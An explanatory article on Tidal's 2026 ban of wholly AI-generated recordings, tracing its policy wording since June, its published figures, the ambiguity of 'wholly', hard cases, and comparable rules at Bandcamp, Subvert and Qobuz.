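# Tidal's line between fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music

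## Tidal, AI-made tracks and the policy of November 2026

Tidal is a subscription music streaming service owned by Block, the financial technology company that Jack Dorsey runs. On 24 November 2026 Tidal announced that from 9 December it would delete, reject and ban recordings made entirely by generative AI, which it calls "wholly AI-generated". Music that people make with some help from AI can stay.

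Tidal published the decision on X under the title "TIDAL Is Deleting, Rejecting, and Banning Fully AI-Generated Music" (Houghton, 2026, *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*). Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at Block, also posted estimates of how many tracks would be removed and urged rival services to follow. Boles (2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*), Engadget and Variety misspell his surname as "Anderson".

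### The service and its owners

According to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026), the Scandinavian company Aspiro launched Tidal in 2010. A company owned by the rapper Jay-Z bought it in 2015 and rebranded it as the first artist-owned streaming service, with Beyoncé, Rihanna and Jack White among the shareholders. Block has owned it since a sale worth nearly $300 million in 2021, and Jay-Z still sits on the board.

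Tidal is small compared with Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* describes it as having built its name on high-quality audio and on giving artists a bigger share of the proceeds. In keeping with that history, Tidal presents the ban as a measure on behalf of working musicians and their pay.

### How a track reaches Tidal and earns money

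Musicians cannot upload tracks directly to Spotify, Apple Music or the French service Deezer. According to Associated Press' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, labels and distribution companies usually send in the work of artists they have under contract, and everyone else can use a self-service distributor. Most of Tidal's catalogue arrives the same way. Each delivery contains an audio file and metadata, which includes the title, the artist's name, the credits and, increasingly, a statement about any use of AI. Tidal does not see how a track was made and has only the file and what the distributor declared.

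Tidal Upload lets independent artists put music on the service themselves, without a distributor. MusicRadar reported at the launch that Upload was free, was open only to artists in the United States aged 18 or over, and paid no streaming royalties. Artists could still hope to earn money from their uploads through direct sales to fans.

For music that earns royalties, Spotify, Apple Music and several other services use a pro rata model, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. The service sets aside one pool and divides it according to each artist's share of all streams. Suppose the pool holds $1 million for a month in which subscribers play tracks 100 million times. An artist with one million of those plays has 1% of the total and receives $10,000. If AI-made tracks add 25 million plays but bring in no new subscribers, the pool stays the same size,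 and the artist's million plays are now 0.8% of the total and earn $8,000. If the service excludes the AI plays from the calculation, the artist receives $10,000 again.

Fraudsters can upload tracks in bulk and use bots to stream them. Each bot play that the service fails to catch draws money from the pool, just as a listener's play would.

### Recordings and compositions

Every track on a streaming service involves two works, a recording and a composition. The recording is the fixed audio of a particular performance or production. The composition is the song itself, including its melody, harmony and lyrics, regardless of who or what performs it. One composition can have hundreds of recordings, and a recording often has a different owner from its composition.

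AI can generate either the composition or the recording. On 28 June 2026 The Velvet Sundown, which 404 Media counts among AI-generated bands, released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You" on Spotify and Tidal. Parton wrote the song decades before this technology existed, so only the recording could be AI-generated. The reverse also happens, when a human singer and band record a song whose words and tune came from a chatbot.

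Tidal's ban applies to recordings. Houghton reported that Tidal will take no action against AI-generated compositions, so the ban does not affect the studio band in the second example.

### What Suno, Udio and Lyria produce

Pop musicians were working with AI well before the current surge in AI-made music. Taryn Southern's *I AM AI* (2018) and Holly Herndon's *Proto* (2019) were both made with a good deal of AI assistance. In *Ai music is flooding streaming services but who wants it*, O'Brien dates the surge to the launch of two generative music tools, Suno in December 2023 and Udio in April 2024.

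A user of either tool types a short description, perhaps of a slow country ballad about a closed factory, and gets back a finished, mixed track with vocals and instruments. Google's Lyria is a similar system. None of this takes musical training, and Fortune (2026) described novices making professional-sounding songs in seconds. With such a tool and a self-service distributor, one person with no instrument or studio can release music faster than any band could.

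### From the AI tag to the ban

Tidal's first policy on AI music, published on 29 June 2026, was much milder than the ban it adopted less than six months later. Tony Gervino, Tidal's editor-in-chief, introduced the first policy in a post titled *Tidal’s introducing a new AI policy to protect artists and their fans* (Gervino, 2026). He began by denying any wish to "bash technological advancement". His narrower complaint was about inboxes full of music that was entirely AI-made and impersonated existing artists for money.

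Under the June policy, Tidal accepted AI-generated music but would put an "AI" badge on any track it identified as wholly AI-generated. Such tracks would earn no royalties, and those uploaded through Tidal Upload could not be sold to fans. Tidal promised to remove AI-generated music that impersonated artists or was used for fraud. It also told distributors that they must identify AI-generated content "before it reaches our platform", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*.

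Tidal was not considering removing everything else outright at that point. It wrote in its policy that "Artists should have the freedom to create with AI tools" and that listeners should be free to choose what they hear. TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music* reproduces the passage. Tidal also left open whether music from properly licensed AI models might one day deserve royalties.

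Reports disagree about when the royalties stopped. Music Business Worldwide and PYMNTS's *Tidal Eliminates Royalties for Fully AI-Generated Music* dated the cut-off to 29 June, the day of publication, in line with an announcement on Tidal's website that AI-generated music would not be monetizable "starting today". Tidal's other texts point to 15 July. Gervino's post included the loss of royalties in a policy that "goes into effect on July 15", and Tidal's *AI Policy*, a help page from the same period, told artists that identified tracks would stop being eligible from that date. Tidal also told 404 Media that the effect on royalties would begin on 15 July, because it would use its detection tools from then on to determine how to treat particular tracks. The later date is better for the practical change, since Tidal announced the rule on 29 June but began applying it, together with the tag,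 on 15 July.

Over the following months Tidal gave listeners a way to avoid recordings it had labelled as AI. A later version of its *AI Policy* describes an optional setting that stops these recordings from playing and removes them from personal recommendations.

The November decision ends that choice for wholly AI-generated recordings. From 9 December Tidal will do three things:

- delete the recordings of this kind already in its catalogue, a job it expects to finish by the start of 2027;
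- forbid distributors to deliver any more of them;
- reject deliveries whose metadata states that a track came solely from generative AI tools.

Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) reported that Tidal will also act on what its own tools detect, even if the distributor has not disclosed that a track is AI-generated. The same rules apply to Tidal Upload. Andersen said Tidal made the change because tagging AI-generated tracks and cutting off their royalties had not been enough.

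### The figures Tidal has published

Tidal and Andersen supported the announcement with figures that measure different things over different periods, and headlines have tended to conflate them.

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | Share of all tracks delivered to Tidal that it detected as wholly AI-generated | The 90 days before the announcement |
| Above 60% | The same share on the highest single day | 6 November 2026 |
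| About 27 million | Tracks in the catalogue with the AI tag, or 6.3% of the catalogue | At the announcement |
| 94% | Share of those tagged tracks that Tidal attributes to Suno | At the announcement |
| 96% | Share of the tagged tracks with no plays at all | The previous three months |
| Over 65,000 | Tracks Tidal removed automatically because it suspected impersonation of an artist's name | Before the announcement |
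| 29 million | Tracks Andersen expects Tidal to delete | By early 2027 |
| 80,000 to 85,000 a day | Submissions Andersen expects Tidal to reject | Once the ban is in force |

All of these figures are Tidal's own counts or forecasts, and nearly all rest on its detector, which comes from the French company Ircam Amplify. The table counts any AI-made recording the detector misses as human music, and any human recording it wrongly flags as AI. The reports also differ slightly. Stereogum gives 60,000 removals for impersonation, while the others give 65,000. Boles credits the 6.3% to the trade publication Music Business Worldwide, but Houghton lists it with Tidal's internal data.

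A similar figure from Deezer partly supports the 43%. Deezer, which has its own system for detecting AI music, said in April 2026 that more than 44% of its new deliveries were wholly AI-generated, close to 75,000 tracks a day. The support is only partial because distributors commonly send the same track to many services, so Tidal and Deezer are to some extent counting the same files, and because two detectors can make the same mistakes.

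If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of the catalogue, the whole catalogue holds nearly 430 million. If 80,000 to 85,000 rejections a day are 43% of deliveries, Tidal receives between 185,000 and 200,000 tracks daily. The tag had existed for 132 days when Tidal made its announcement, and even at 85,000 a day, only about 11 million tracks would have been tagged in that time. Most of the 27 million were therefore probably in the catalogue before July, and Tidal must have run its detector over old music as well as new deliveries.

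The gap between 27 million tagged tracks and 29 million expected deletions is harder to account for, and Boles found no report that explained it. At the rate Andersen gives, another 1.2 to 1.3 million wholly AI-generated tracks would enter the catalogue between 24 November and 9 December, before the ban begins, which would account for part of the gap. The remaining 700,000 or so may be older recordings that Tidal has yet to scan or tag, or the forecast may be a round number.

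## What Tidal means by wholly AI-generated

Since June, Tidal has worded its definition of AI-generated music in several ways, and the differences affect whether a song with human-written lyrics or a single human-played part can stay on the service.

| Text | How Tidal described AI-generated music | What Tidal acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document, 29 June | "Wholly or substantially generated" by generative AI | Wholly AI-generated music |
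| Help page, end of June | Music "wholly generated" using generative AI | Wholly AI-generated music |
| Help page, early August | Recordings "wholly generated" using generative AI | Wholly AI-generated recordings, but no compositions |
| Announcement, 24 November | "Wholly AI-generated" music | Wholly AI-generated tracks |

### From June to August

The policy document of 29 June gave the widest definition of AI-generated music, which TechRadar quoted as music "wholly or substantially generated by generative artificial intelligence". Tidal added that AI was not new to music-making and that the policy was aimed at the recent spread of "text-prompted" generation.

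Tidal's plan was narrower than that definition. It would tag only wholly AI-generated music at first and extend the tag to substantially AI-generated music later. Tidal's website was inconsistent about royalties. 404 Media quoted one sentence under which "AI-generated music will not be monetizable" and another under which Tidal would withhold royalties from music it identified as wholly AI-generated. Because the definition includes the word "substantially", a musician with a mostly AI-made track would lose royalties under the first sentence but keep them under the second. Gervino wrote only of "wholly", "completely" and "100%" AI-generated music in his post of the same day, so Tidal probably meant the narrower rule.

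The help page removed the conflict. In the version online at the end of June, Tidal defined AI-generated music as music "wholly generated" with generative AI, and used "substantially" only in a sentence about future plans. The definition therefore didn't cover mostly AI-made tracks for the time being. The page also left out the remark about text prompts, so its definition applied whatever the user put into the tool.

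By early August Tidal had changed "music" to "recordings" in its definition and added that it would take no action on AI-generated compositions. "Music" can mean a composition or a recording, so under the June wording a band that had recorded a chatbot's song could reasonably have worried about being tagged. The August wording made clear that the tag would not apply to the band. It was less favourable to songwriters who let AI perform their songs, because a definition that covers only recordings does not obviously take human composition into account.

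### The November wording

Tidal kept the phrase "wholly AI-generated" in its November statement. Giella, Landymore (2026) in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*, and Parrish (2026) in *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music, Deleting 29 Million Songs From The App* all quote it from there. The statement's title has "fully" instead of "wholly", apparently with the same meaning.

Reports of the new rule for distributors use another word, "solely". According to AlternativeTo's *TIDAL will ban & delete all fully AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), Tidal will reject deliveries whose metadata indicates that the music was generated solely with AI tools. Houghton and Boles give the rule in nearly the same words. None of the three uses quotation marks, so the sentence is a paraphrase. But three writers are unlikely to have chosen "solely" independently, so the word may well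 be Tidal's.

As far as the coverage shows, the tool names also come from the reporters. AlternativeTo mentions Suno and Lyria when describing the tracks Tidal had been tagging since the summer, and Boles mentions Suno, Udio and Lyria when describing the ban. Tidal may have named some tools itself, since both lists include Lyria, a less obvious example than Udio. Either way, the names are best taken as examples. Tidal's help page defines the class by the use of generative AI and mentions no product, so a track from another generator would be treated the same way.

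Tidal's publicity has been less precise than its rule. Houghton reported that Tidal followed the statement with "Bye AI music", and Andersen wrote of "all AI-generated songs" when giving a figure that covers only tagged tracks. Many songs with an AI voice or an AI drum part can stay, though a listener who took the slogan literally would expect them all to disappear on 9 December.

### The test of every component

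Neither version of the help page explains what "wholly" means. Tidal did explain it to 404 Media in June, and in that outlet's paraphrase the answer amounts to a test:

*A track is wholly AI-generated if generative AI made every component of it.*

Boles noted that Tidal's November announcement did not explain how the company decides that a track is wholly AI-generated. The June answer is therefore still the best guide to what the ban covers, although Tidal gave it when the only penalties were a tag and the loss of royalties.

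A track with even one human-made component doesn't count as wholly AI-generated, so Tidal's ban doesn't apply to it. Suppose a track consists of a voice, a guitar, a bass and drums. Tidal bans the track if a generative music tool produced all four parts, but allows it if a person played the bass and AI made the other three. The proportion doesn't matter, so one human part among forty would also be enough.

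Listeners quickly noticed that a small human contribution could take a song outside this definition. The distributor iMusician's blog post on the June policy, *TIDAL Introduces AI Policy, Bans Fully AI-Generated Tracks From Generating Royalties*, quoted a Reddit user who asked about a track that was 95% AI-generated, and about an AI song with the uploader "playing the triangle in the background". The user argued that such a song could still earn money and would carry no label. Tidal has now attached a ban to the same definition, so such a song would also stay on the service. Parrish reported that many people made the same objection in November, saying that "wholly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

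The loophole would be easy to use in bulk. Someone could record one triangle note and have a script mix it into ten thousand Suno tracks. Each track would then contain a component that a person played, so none would be wholly AI-generated under the test as Tidal described it. The tracks might still not survive in practice, because Tidal's detector could flag them and its separate rule against fraud mentions unusual upload activity.

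Tidal's answer, at least as 404 Media paraphrased it, also leaves unclear when a component counts as "made" by AI. For example, a singer might record a vocal line and then have software replace the voice with a synthetic one. The vocal is an AI component if any use of generative AI counts, but a human one if AI has to generate the whole component.

### Whether lyrics and melody count

The word "component" is ambiguous, and this affects far more tracks than the triangle does. "Component" could mean only the parts of the audio, such as the voice and the instruments, or it could also include the lyrics and melody, which belong to the composition. The two readings give different results whenever a person wrote the song and AI performed it.

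| Track | If only audio parts count | If lyrics and melody count too |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the song and generated all the audio | Banned | Banned |
| A person wrote the lyrics, and AI did the rest | Banned | Allowed |
| AI generated a new recording of an existing human-written song | Banned | Allowed |
| AI wrote the song, and people sang and played it | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI wrote and performed the song, and a person added a triangle | Allowed | Allowed |

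The August limit to recordings fits the audio-only reading well. If the definition concerns recordings, it doesn't matter who wrote the song. A human performance of an AI-written song would not be wholly AI-generated, but an AI performance could be, even if a human wrote the song.

On the wider reading, the same limit achieves very little. A human performance of an AI-written song already has human components, the voice and the instruments, so Tidal would not have needed to exempt compositions to protect it. The wider reading would also exempt AI-generated covers of any song a person wrote, which is odd for a policy against AI-made tracks. For example, The Velvet Sundown's version of "I Will Always Love You" would be exempt because Dolly Parton wrote the words and the tune.

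Another argument for the audio-only reading is that every track from a text-prompted tool begins with something a person typed. If typed input counted as a human component, no such track would be wholly AI-generated and the ban would apply to almost nothing, so some human text must not count. A defender of the wider reading can answer that lyrics differ from a prompt because the listener hears them in the finished song. The distinction is fair, but Tidal has never made it.

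There is some evidence that writing the lyrics could be enough to keep a track from counting as wholly AI-generated. In the June announcement on its website, which 404 Media quoted, Tidal made it a priority that royalties go to works "directly produced, written, and performed by people", so it evidently saw writing as part of what makes music human. Boles describes the tracks that may stay as those where a human artist "still writes, performs or produces", which would allow a track whose lyrics were written by a person and sung by Suno. But the "or" is Boles's wording. Tidal used "and" in a sentence describing the music it most wants to pay for, and that is a much higher standard than the minimum for staying in the catalogue.

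Tidal's current texts better support the audio-only reading, though Tidal has not settled the question. If that reading is right, a songwriter who wrote all the words and music of a song but generated the performance with AI will lose that recording on Tidal. The songwriter could still release a new recording of the same composition with a human singer.

Many people may be in this position without knowing it. *TIDAL Says Fully AI-Generated Music Won't Earn Royalties*, from the AI music newsletter Zinstrel (2026), cites a Sonic Intelligence Academy report on AI music creators whose work had charted. About 90% of them used Suno, but only 19% classed their own work as fully AI-generated. The rest described it as AI-assisted or as a hybrid of human and AI work. These are self-descriptions from a group far more committed than the typical bulk uploader. Still, someone who writes lyrics and has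 Suno generate the music could honestly choose "hybrid", and Tidal would ban the result if its rule applies to the audio alone.

The status of editing is unclear under either reading. A reader who commented on Zinstrel's article described generating many fragments, then cutting, layering, arranging and mixing them into a finished record. AI generated every sound in such a record, but a person chose and placed them. The record is banned unless arrangement counts as a component, as well as sound.

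### The track that is 99% AI-generated

In the August version of its help page, Tidal responded to the objection about partly AI-made music under the question "What if my track is 99% AI-generated (or less)?" Tidal said some partially AI-generated content might remain unlabelled because it was concentrating on wholly AI-generated content. It added that the policy was "a living document" and might change as the technology advanced.

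Tidal concedes the point but does not define what the 99% is a percentage of. Possible measures, such as share of components and playing time, give very different results. A human bass part might be one of a track's four components and play for the whole song, while a triangle note might be one of five and last a single second. The choice of measure doesn't matter under the every-component test, because a track that is less than 100% AI-generated doesn't count as wholly AI-generated. "99%" is best read as a loose way of saying "nearly all".

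Tidal's line between AI-assisted and wholly AI-generated music now has greater consequences for tracks close to it. In August, Tidal labelled tracks just over the line and stopped their royalties, but kept them in its catalogue. From 9 December, it will remove them. Tracks just short of the line will remain available without a label and continue to earn royalties.

Tidal stopped at "wholly" for a practical reason. On the help page it cited "limitations in AI-detection technology" and its wish to avoid false positives, which are human recordings that a detector wrongly flags as AI. The signs of AI are fainter in a track that also contains real playing, and a detector sensitive enough to catch every such track would probably also flag more music by people who had used AI lightly or not at all. Tidal treated mostly AI-made music as something it could not yet identify safely, and did not argue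 there that such music is acceptable in itself.

The page's instructions for appeals fit the definition poorly. In August Tidal invited appeals from artists who believed it had wrongly identified their track as wholly AI-generated and who "did not use AI to create the recording". A musician who played bass over an AI-generated backing would not meet the second condition. Read literally, the definition exempts that musician's track, but the musician cannot appeal if the detector mislabels it. The June version did not include the second condition, and in it Tidal offered to consider information about how the artist had made the music.

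### The promise to go further

Tidal has said since June that it intends to move the line. In its policy document, as TechRadar quoted it, Tidal promised to extend "this tag" to substantially AI-generated content as detection became more reliable. On the help page, it promised to extend its "actions", a broader term that then covered both the tag and the loss of royalties. The August version repeated the promise for recordings.

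There is little evidence that the November policy keeps Tidal's promise to extend the rule. Houghton wrote that Tidal will enforce it only against wholly AI-generated recordings "for now", which suggests that an extension is still planned. But the same sentence mentions false positives and the exemption for compositions, as the August help page does, so he may have taken all of it from that page. Giella, Parrish, Boles and Landymore do not mention an extension. AlternativeTo reported only that Tidal would continue to share what it finds and act on it, which does not commit Tidal to covering a wider class of music. It is unclear whether Tidal has renewed the promise, though it does not appear to have withdrawn it.

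If the promise stands in its August wording, makers of mostly AI-generated music will soon risk having their recordings deleted. When Tidal made the promise, the "actions" it mentioned meant a badge and lost income.

Tidal has not said how much AI would make a recording "substantially" AI-generated. Zinstrel pointed out in the summer that the threshold and who sets it were both undecided, and they still are. For example, a song might have four human musicians playing behind an AI-generated singer. Only one of its five parts would be AI-generated, but that part carries the words and the tune, and most listeners would notice it first. Tidal allows such a song today but has published nothing about whether a later version of its policy would.

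## What counts as AI-assisted, tested on hard cases

Tidal has not published a definition of AI-assisted music. In November it said only that tracks made with AI assistance could stay, as Giella and GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) both reported. Because Tidal bans only wholly AI-generated recordings, it allows everything else, including a rock album that an engineer cleaned up with AI and a Suno song with one real guitar part.

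### The uses that Tidal and reporters have named

The June post by Tidal's editor-in-chief, Gervino, comes closest to a list of approved uses. He wrote that artists could use AI to build tools for recording and engineering, automate their workflow, build their own instruments and get past a creative block. He added that these uses were not the reason for the new rules.

In most of these examples a person still makes the music, but the instruments are more complicated. A musician might use AI to write the code for a software synthesizer and then play it like any other keyboard. Or the instrument might be a generative model that produces new sound whenever the musician presses a key. If Tidal approves of the second kind too, it must be judging a part by who performed it rather than by what produced the sound. Gervino probably did not have anything so specific in mind.

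His remark about creative blocks is easier to apply. AI might supply one chord or a whole chorus to get a musician past a block. Tidal has said since August that it takes no action on AI-generated compositions, so a band can record that chorus without risking a penalty there.

Reporters have added their own examples. Houghton lists mixing, production aids and stem separation, which splits a finished mix into parts such as voice, bass and drums. The Beatles' "Now and Then" (2023) depended on stem separation because John Lennon's voice survived only on a cassette, with a piano over it. The record is clearly not AI-generated, so it does little to show where the line is.

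Houghton also describes the permitted music as "human-led production", which is a stricter standard than Tidal's. Tidal accepts a track even if AI led its production, as long as AI didn't make all of it. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) describes a spectrum from minor help, such as cleaning up audio or suggesting chords, to full automation. Houghton's examples fall near the minor-help end, and Tidal's ban applies only to full automation. Neither Tidal nor the reporters have given examples from in between.

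Other organisations directly define what they permit. The music platform Subvert names acceptable tools, such as LANDR's automatic mastering, in its AI policy and requires artistic decisions beyond prompting and selecting. According to DW, Australia's chart body counts a recording as AI-assisted only if it remains substantially human-created. A Suno song with one real guitar part would probably fail both tests.

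### How people work with generative music tools

Suno matters most here because Tidal attributes 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno. Tidal is probably receiving few new songs from Udio. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that Udio's settlement with Universal Music Group keeps subscribers' songs inside Udio's app and off streaming services.

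In the simplest method, a person types a description and accepts the words, tune and performance that the tool generates. ElevenMusic, a rival to Suno from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, offers a little more choice. According to AI Musicpreneur's *Top 5 AI Music News* (2026), its users can choose an xAI or an OpenAI engine to write the lyrics, and can remix any track with one click. Neither option adds anything that a person wrote or played. ElevenMusic also trains its model on licensed music, but Tidal's definition makes no exception for licensed models.

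Many Suno users write the lyrics themselves. Suno then composes a melody and generates the vocals and instruments, so all of the audio is AI-generated even though a person wrote the words.

A user can also upload audio, perhaps a hummed tune or a rough demo with voice and guitar. What happens next matters a good deal for Tidal's rule:

- The tool may generate a new performance that follows the uploaded melody, often in another style. None of the user's own singing or playing remains in the result.
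- The tool may keep the uploaded voice and generate an accompaniment around it. The user's performance is then part of the finished track.

A songwriter could spend the same evening on either version and hardly notice that one contains a human performance and the other does not.

Someone who dislikes the second chorus of a generated song can change two lines and regenerate just that section until they like the result. Even if this takes hours and dozens of attempts, the finished track will still consist entirely of generated audio. Tidal's test, at least as 404 Media reported it, depends on what made each component, regardless of how long a person spent choosing.

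Users can export the voice, drums, bass and other parts of an AI-generated track as separate files and open them in ordinary recording software. They can then mute the AI voice and sing the song themselves, or replace the bass with a real one. This is the simplest way to turn a wholly AI-generated track into one that Tidal accepts.

The industry's metadata can describe some of these mixtures. Interspace Music's *What the World Cup Gave Music* explains that Spotify worked with DDEX, which sets delivery standards, on an AI disclosure field. Rightsholders can use it to mark AI in the vocals, instrumentation or post-production. Those categories don't cover who wrote the song, so a prompt-only track and a track with human lyrics would carry the same marks if Suno performed both. Tidal plans to reject tracks whose metadata attributes them solely to AI, but it's unclear whether it would treat AI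 marks in all three categories as sole attribution to AI.

### Nine tracks under both readings of the test

The table applies the every-component test to nine kinds of track, first counting only the audio parts, then also the lyrics and melody. In the last column, "Tidal's texts" means the verdict follows from something Tidal has published, and "Tidal's June answer" means it depends on 404 Media's paraphrase of what Tidal told the outlet.

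| Track | Lyrics | Melody | Voice | Instruments | Editing | If only audio parts count | If lyrics and melody count too | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A band's own song, mixed with AI | Human | Human | Human | Human | AI | Allowed | Allowed | Tidal's texts |
| AI-written song performed by people | AI | AI | Human | Human | Human | Allowed | Allowed | Tidal's texts |
| Human voice over a generated backing | Human | Human | Human | AI | Human | Allowed | Allowed | Tidal's June answer |
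| Generated song with one human guitar part | AI | AI | AI | AI and human | AI | Allowed | Allowed | Tidal's June answer |
| Human lyrics sung by Suno | Human | AI | AI | AI | AI | Banned | Allowed | Inference |
| Human demo re-rendered by AI | Human | Human | AI | AI | AI | Banned | Allowed | Inference |
| Human vocal converted to an AI voice, over a generated backing | Human | Human | AI and human | AI | AI | Unclear | Allowed | Inference |
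| Generated song that a person only cut and mastered | AI | AI | AI | AI | Human | Probably banned | Probably banned | Inference |
| Prompt-only song | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | Banned | Banned | Tidal's texts |

The first and last cases in the table are clear. Tidal bans a song generated entirely from a prompt and allows one that people sing and play, even if a chatbot wrote it. Tidal also seems to allow a human voice over a generated backing and a generated song with a real guitar part, but the only source for those two cases is one outlet's summary of an email.

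The re-rendered demo is the hardest case to accept. A songwriter writes every word and note of a song, then sings and plays it into a phone. Suno turns the demo into a polished record that keeps the tune and perhaps some of the phrasing. If only audio parts count, Tidal treats this record the same as one made by typing "sad country song". But the policy is about recordings, and nobody sings or plays on this one. The songwriter's work remains in the composition, which the policy doesn't cover.

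The converted voice is harder to classify. It resembles playing an AI-built instrument, because a person decides the timing, pitch and emphasis and a model supplies the sound. Gervino approves of such instruments, so the vocal should probably count as human. But 404 Media's paraphrase refers to components "made using" generative AI, which, read strictly, could include any vocal that had passed through such software. The track stays only if the vocal counts as human, because everything else in its audio is AI-generated.

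The table lists a generated song that a person only edited as "probably banned" under both readings. Editing is something people do to the parts of a recording, so in ordinary language it isn't a part itself. If editing counted as a part, trimming two seconds of silence from the end of a Suno track would be enough to escape the ban.

There is a good argument, however, for counting extensive arrangement as a human component. DJ Shadow made *Endtroducing.....* (1996) almost entirely from samples of other people's records, and listeners credit him as its creator because of how he selected and combined them. Someone who cuts up a hundred generated fragments and builds a new track from them is doing similar work. It seems inconsistent to credit this work when the fragments come from old vinyl but not when they come from Suno. Tidal could recognise extensive arrangement without recognising a trim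 or a mastering pass, but it would then have to decide how much arranging is enough.

### The Velvet Sundown's "I Will Always Love You"

The Velvet Sundown became the best-known AI band in the summer of 2025. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a paper on Spotify and cultural labour, reports that the band reached nearly a million Spotify listeners within a few weeks, while a human artist often needs six months to a year to see results. The band's biography quoted praise from Billboard that Billboard had never published, and was later changed to describe the band as a synthetic music project under human creative direction.

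The band's cover of Dolly Parton's song came out the day before Tidal published its first AI policy. When 404 Media checked, the cover was on Tidal without an AI label, and the band's page there had no biography. Another AI act, Breaking Rust, did have a Tidal biography, which identified its country music as AI-generated.

Tidal did not begin tagging until 15 July, so the missing label is not evidence of how it classified the cover. It is not publicly known whether Tidal tagged the cover after that date, so the cover's fate on 9 December is also uncertain.

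Parton contributed only the composition to the cover. Vrchoticky (2026), in *Why Dolly Parton Refused To Let Elvis Presley Cover I Will Always Love You*, recounts that Presley's manager, Colonel Tom Parker, asked for half of the publishing rights and that Parton refused. Publishing rights belong to the song and bring in money from other people's recordings of it, so Parton can have a financial interest in a cover she hasn't sung on or even heard. Tidal's help page says that wholly AI-generated recordings are not eligible for royalties, but doesn't explain whether this also affects the songwriter when the recording is a cover.

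If nobody sang or played on the cover, it has the same components as the re-rendered demo in the table. Tidal's test therefore cannot distinguish a songwriter who uses AI to perform her own song from a stranger who uses AI to perform somebody else's. Tidal must ban both if it counts only audio parts, and allow both if it also counts the composition. The band's "human creative direction" doesn't help its case much either way, because choosing a song and picking the best of several results adds no new component.

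The cover also shows how easily uploaders could exploit the wider reading. Plenty of human-written songs, such as "Amazing Grace", are out of copyright, so a bulk uploader would not need to write anything. A script could generate ten thousand versions in different styles, all with human-written words and melody. Under the wider reading, Tidal would have to accept them all, although it says it wants to remove mass-produced recordings like these. This is a strong practical reason for Tidal to count only the audio.

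### How small a human part is enough

Counting only the audio would exclude the ten thousand hymns, but a track with a token human part would still be allowed. That part may not even have to come from a musician, because Tidal requires only a component that generative AI did not make, not a human performance. A preset rhythm from a 1980s drum machine would qualify, and so might a recording of rain.

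The songwriter with the re-rendered demo can satisfy this rule easily and fairly honestly by mixing the guitar from her original phone recording into the AI version. The track then contains a real performance by the person who wrote the song. The main difficulty is that she has to know about the rule, which Tidal's public announcements do not explain.

A bulk uploader can do the same, with far less justification, by using a script to add a drum-machine loop to every generated track. The uploader could then truthfully state in the metadata that the tracks did not come solely from generative AI tools. If Tidal removed them because its detector flagged them, it would be deleting tracks that its own definition allows.

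Read literally, Tidal's separate rule on fraud also doesn't cover a track with an added drum loop. On its August help page, Tidal reserves the right to decide whether someone is distributing content mainly for fraudulent purposes. But the rule applies to "AI-generated music", and the same page defines AI-generated recordings as wholly generated ones. Tidal's general terms probably still allow it to act against someone who uploads thousands of such tracks, but they would be much harder to use against someone who uploads one.

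Tidal could instead decide to ignore trivial additions. Boles cites a Variety report that Tidal itself will determine which tracks qualify for removal, so it may have that discretion. An inaudible drum loop is an easy case, but an audible, unimportant tambourine is harder, and Tidal would soon have to decide how much human work a track needs. A bulk uploader who knew the minimum could then write a script to meet it.

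## Where other services and copyright law draw the line

Bandcamp and Subvert both require more human work than Tidal does, so adding one drum loop to a Suno track would not make it acceptable on either. Bandcamp, an online record store and music community, announced in January 2026 that it would no longer permit music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI", as Ars Technica reported. Tidal still accepts substantially AI-generated music. Bandcamp did not define "substantial part", so its staff have to judge cases such as a song with a human singer, real drums, and a generated guitar and bass.

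Bandcamp relies on users to flag these tracks and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, doubts that manual review can keep up, and cites a study in which 97% of participants could not tell whether tracks were wholly AI-generated. But users can have grounds for suspicion other than a track's sound, such as an act releasing an album every week without ever having played a concert.

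Subvert, a cooperative music platform, judges music by who originated its creative content. It prohibits works whose composition, vocal performance, arrangement or core sound came from generative AI. A band that records a tune composed by AI breaks this rule, although Tidal accepts the same recording. Artists may use AI for mixing, mastering, pitch correction and noise reduction without disclosing it. Subvert allows a synthetic voice only if the model was trained solely on the artist's own singing or if the person it imitates has given documented consent.

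A paid panel of Subvert members decides disputed cases. It gives great weight to whether artists can describe in detail how they made the work, and it can make exceptions, such as for a disabled musician who relies on AI tools. Tidal could hardly work this way with close to 200,000 deliveries a day.

### Qobuz and Tidal's claim to be first

According to Giella, Andersen said Tidal was the first major streaming service to ban AI music. Qobuz, a smaller subscription service based in Paris, had a similar rule months earlier. Its *AI Charter*, dated January 2026, lists contract clauses "prohibiting delivery of 100% AI-generated content" among the company's measures against fraud. The company supports artists who use AI for mixing, mastering or help with composition. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026) reported in June that Qobuz prohibited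 music created entirely by AI, while Tidal was only preparing to label it.

It is less clear what Qobuz does with such tracks once they are in its catalogue. In February, Qobuz (2026) announced a detector that would tag them in both new and older releases, with the tags visible in its apps. In the same announcement, it promised that AI-generated content "is removed upon detection". Qobuz would have nothing left to tag if it removed every track it detected, but the promise appears in a passage about fraud, so it may have meant only fraudulent uploads. Giella's account supports this reading, since she says Qobuz labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations.

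Tidal was therefore not the first streaming service to forbid deliveries of wholly AI-generated music. Andersen's claim is true only if "major" includes Tidal but excludes Qobuz, which is hard to justify given how small Tidal is. Bandcamp's ban is also older and broader, though Bandcamp is mainly a store. Tidal may still be the first streaming service to set a date for deleting every wholly AI-generated recording it can find.

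### Deezer's tags and Spotify's personas

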